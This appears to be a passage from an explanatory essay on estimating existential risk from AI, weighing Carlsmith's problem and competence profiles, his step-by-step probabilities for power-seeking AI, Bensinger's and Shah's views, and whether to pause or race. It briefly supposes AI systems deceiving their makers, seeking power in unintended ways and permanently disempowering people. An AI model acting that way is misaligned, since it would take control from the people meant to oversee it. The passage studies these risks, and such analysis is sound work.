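Joe Carlsmith separates these two questions in an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* His *problem profile* is the set of technical facts that nobody can change, such as whether ordinary training tends to produce AI systems that deceive their makers. His *competence profile* is the range of problem profiles that civilisation would handle successfully. To find the chance of failure, Carlsmith would multiply the probability of each possible problem profile by the chance of failing on it, then add up the results.

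Suppose someone gives a 60% chance to the easy case in the table, 30% to the hard case and 10% to the nearly impossible one. Learning of the bad record raises their estimate of the total risk from 22.4% to 24.7%.

Carlsmith also splits competence into three parts. *Safety progress* is the ability to build more powerful AI safely, *risk evaluation* is the ability to tell how dangerous the next step is, and *capability restraint* is the ability to hold back when necessary. In his analogy, explorers in a dark cave full of toxic slime need a heat lamp to melt the slime, a torch to see it, and the patience not to walk forward until they have melted it.

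Humanity's record differs a lot between research, judging danger and restraint. Scientists developed COVID-19 vaccines very fast, and experts on pandemics and climate change mostly judged the danger correctly. The worst failures have been in restraint. So the record should worry people most if they think AI safety depends on someone stopping, and much less if they think it depends on research.

#### Where society enters an estimate

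Most published estimates already include a guess about how people will respond. Carlsmith made the best-known attempt to show the steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report on AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make plans and understand their own situation. He gave a probability to each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened:

1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 (65%).
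2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion (65%).
5. This grows until people permanently lose power over their future (40%).
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

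Multiplying these gives about 5%. A year later he had raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary of the report.

Human handling affects several of the steps. The record is most relevant to the fifth, which is that people would fail to contain AI even after it had done enormous damage. Someone made more pessimistic by the history of warning shots might raise the probability of that step from 40% to 60%, which would raise the total from about 5% to 8%. Most disagreements about the third step would change the total much more.

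Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, thinks the case for doom depends even less on society. He explained why in *AGI ruin mostly rests on strong claims about alignment and deployment* (Bensinger, 2023), which answered Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who funds work on AI risk. Moskovitz had written that MIRI's argument was almost more about sociology than computer science, because it assumed that people wouldn't react until too late and wouldn't coordinate. He thought MIRI seemed overconfident because sociology is hard to predict.

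Bensinger replied that he makes strong claims about AI but only weak ones about people. For example, he assumes that if fifty large AI companies had the ability to use dangerous AI, at least one would. If they decided independently, and each had only a 5% chance of doing so, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. The nuclear record is some evidence against this kind of reasoning, since nine countries have nuclear weapons and none has used one in war since 1945. But governments expect retaliation if they use nuclear weapons, whereas companies have a commercial incentive to release AI systems.

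He also expected that if people panicked and banned some AI, they might gain five years or perhaps twenty, but that a catastrophe would still follow unless somebody had solved the technical problem. This puts him near the bottom row of the table, where a better or worse record changes the estimate little.

Stefan Schubert argued that if doom depends on how society responds, and nobody knows how society will respond, then nobody should be very confident of doom. Bensinger acknowledged the tension and said that uncertainty about society's response was one of his biggest reasons for hope. But he thought a good outcome would require people to do many hard and unusual things right, so he could doubt that they would without knowing what they would do instead.

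That is reasonable if the required response is so demanding. For illustration, if an extraordinary effort would cut the risk from 95% to 30%, and the record lowers the chance of such an effort from 5% to 2%, the total risk rises from about 92% to 94%. Bensinger's confidence comes almost entirely from his view of the technical problem, and someone who rejects that view can't reach his estimate from the record on events like Goldsboro or COVID-19.

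Shah made a related point about how much evidence pessimists need. He suggested starting from a 0.1% chance that an accident with a powerful technology would directly cause extinction. Reaching his own estimate of about 10% takes evidence that multiplies the odds by roughly 100, while reaching 50% takes a factor of about 1,000 and 90% about 9,000. When people tell him a single story about things going wrong, he is tempted to ask where they think his 10% comes from.

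A person who says 50% needs evidence about nine times as strong as Shah's. In the hard case in the table, the record multiplied the odds of catastrophe by only 1.3. Shah roughly guessed that his own estimate would rise to perhaps 30% if coordination had basically never worked, and even that would multiply the odds by about 4. The record can therefore explain only part of the gap between Shlegeris's two camps.

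### Opposite conclusions from one low estimate

People who agree that institutions are incompetent still disagree about what to do. Most often, they conclude that people should not build something they can't be trusted to control. Carlsmith understands the strategy of MIRI's leaders as a global pause on advanced AI, followed by "enhanced human labor", which could mean improving human intelligence or running detailed copies of human brains on computers. These minds, which researchers hope would keep human motives, could then work on aligning AI. But governments would have to agree on the pause and enforce it, perhaps for decades, and people with a low opinion of governments have reason to doubt that they could.

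Some people draw the opposite conclusion and want to build advanced AI as fast as possible. They argue that even a small yearly risk of nuclear attack adds up. At 1% a year, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of going 500 years without one. They see the recent return of autocracy and war between states as proof that political progress can't be relied on to remove the danger. In their view, a superhuman AI would have no nation of its own to favour and might find political solutions that people can't. They see it as the best way out of the nuclear age, and they ask anyone who wants to ban it to propose another.

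Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1% a year and one attack in ten leads to a war that destroys civilisation. Waiting ten years to build advanced AI then adds about one percentage point of risk. Suppose the delay also lets institutions improve enough to raise the chance that they handle AI well from 32.5% to 45%. In the hard case, this lowers the risk from AI by about six points, so waiting is clearly better. In the easy case, it lowers the risk by half a point, so building quickly is slightly better.

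Two people with the same low opinion of institutions can disagree about whether to build AI quickly because one thinks AI is hard to control and the other doesn't. The argument for speed is that AI could rescue people from incompetent institutions. But those institutions, including the companies and governments that would build the AI, would first have to make it safe, so the argument works only if that is fairly easy.

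Carlsmith reaches a third conclusion, that institutions should become more competent, partly by using AI. Safe AI could do alignment research, improve forecasts of the danger, and help governments negotiate agreements and check compliance. He doesn't aim for safety no matter how hard the problem turns out to be, and he worries that people who insist on provably safe AI might neglect easier improvements. But he is also disturbed by how many plans amount to accepting death if the problem is hard.

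On this view, a bad record is also a reason to act, because raising the chance of good handling by 12.5 percentage points would remove as much risk as the record added. However, Carlsmith doubts that AI would help much with a pause if governments could already impose one but lacked the will, as many lacked the will to stockpile protective equipment before COVID-19.
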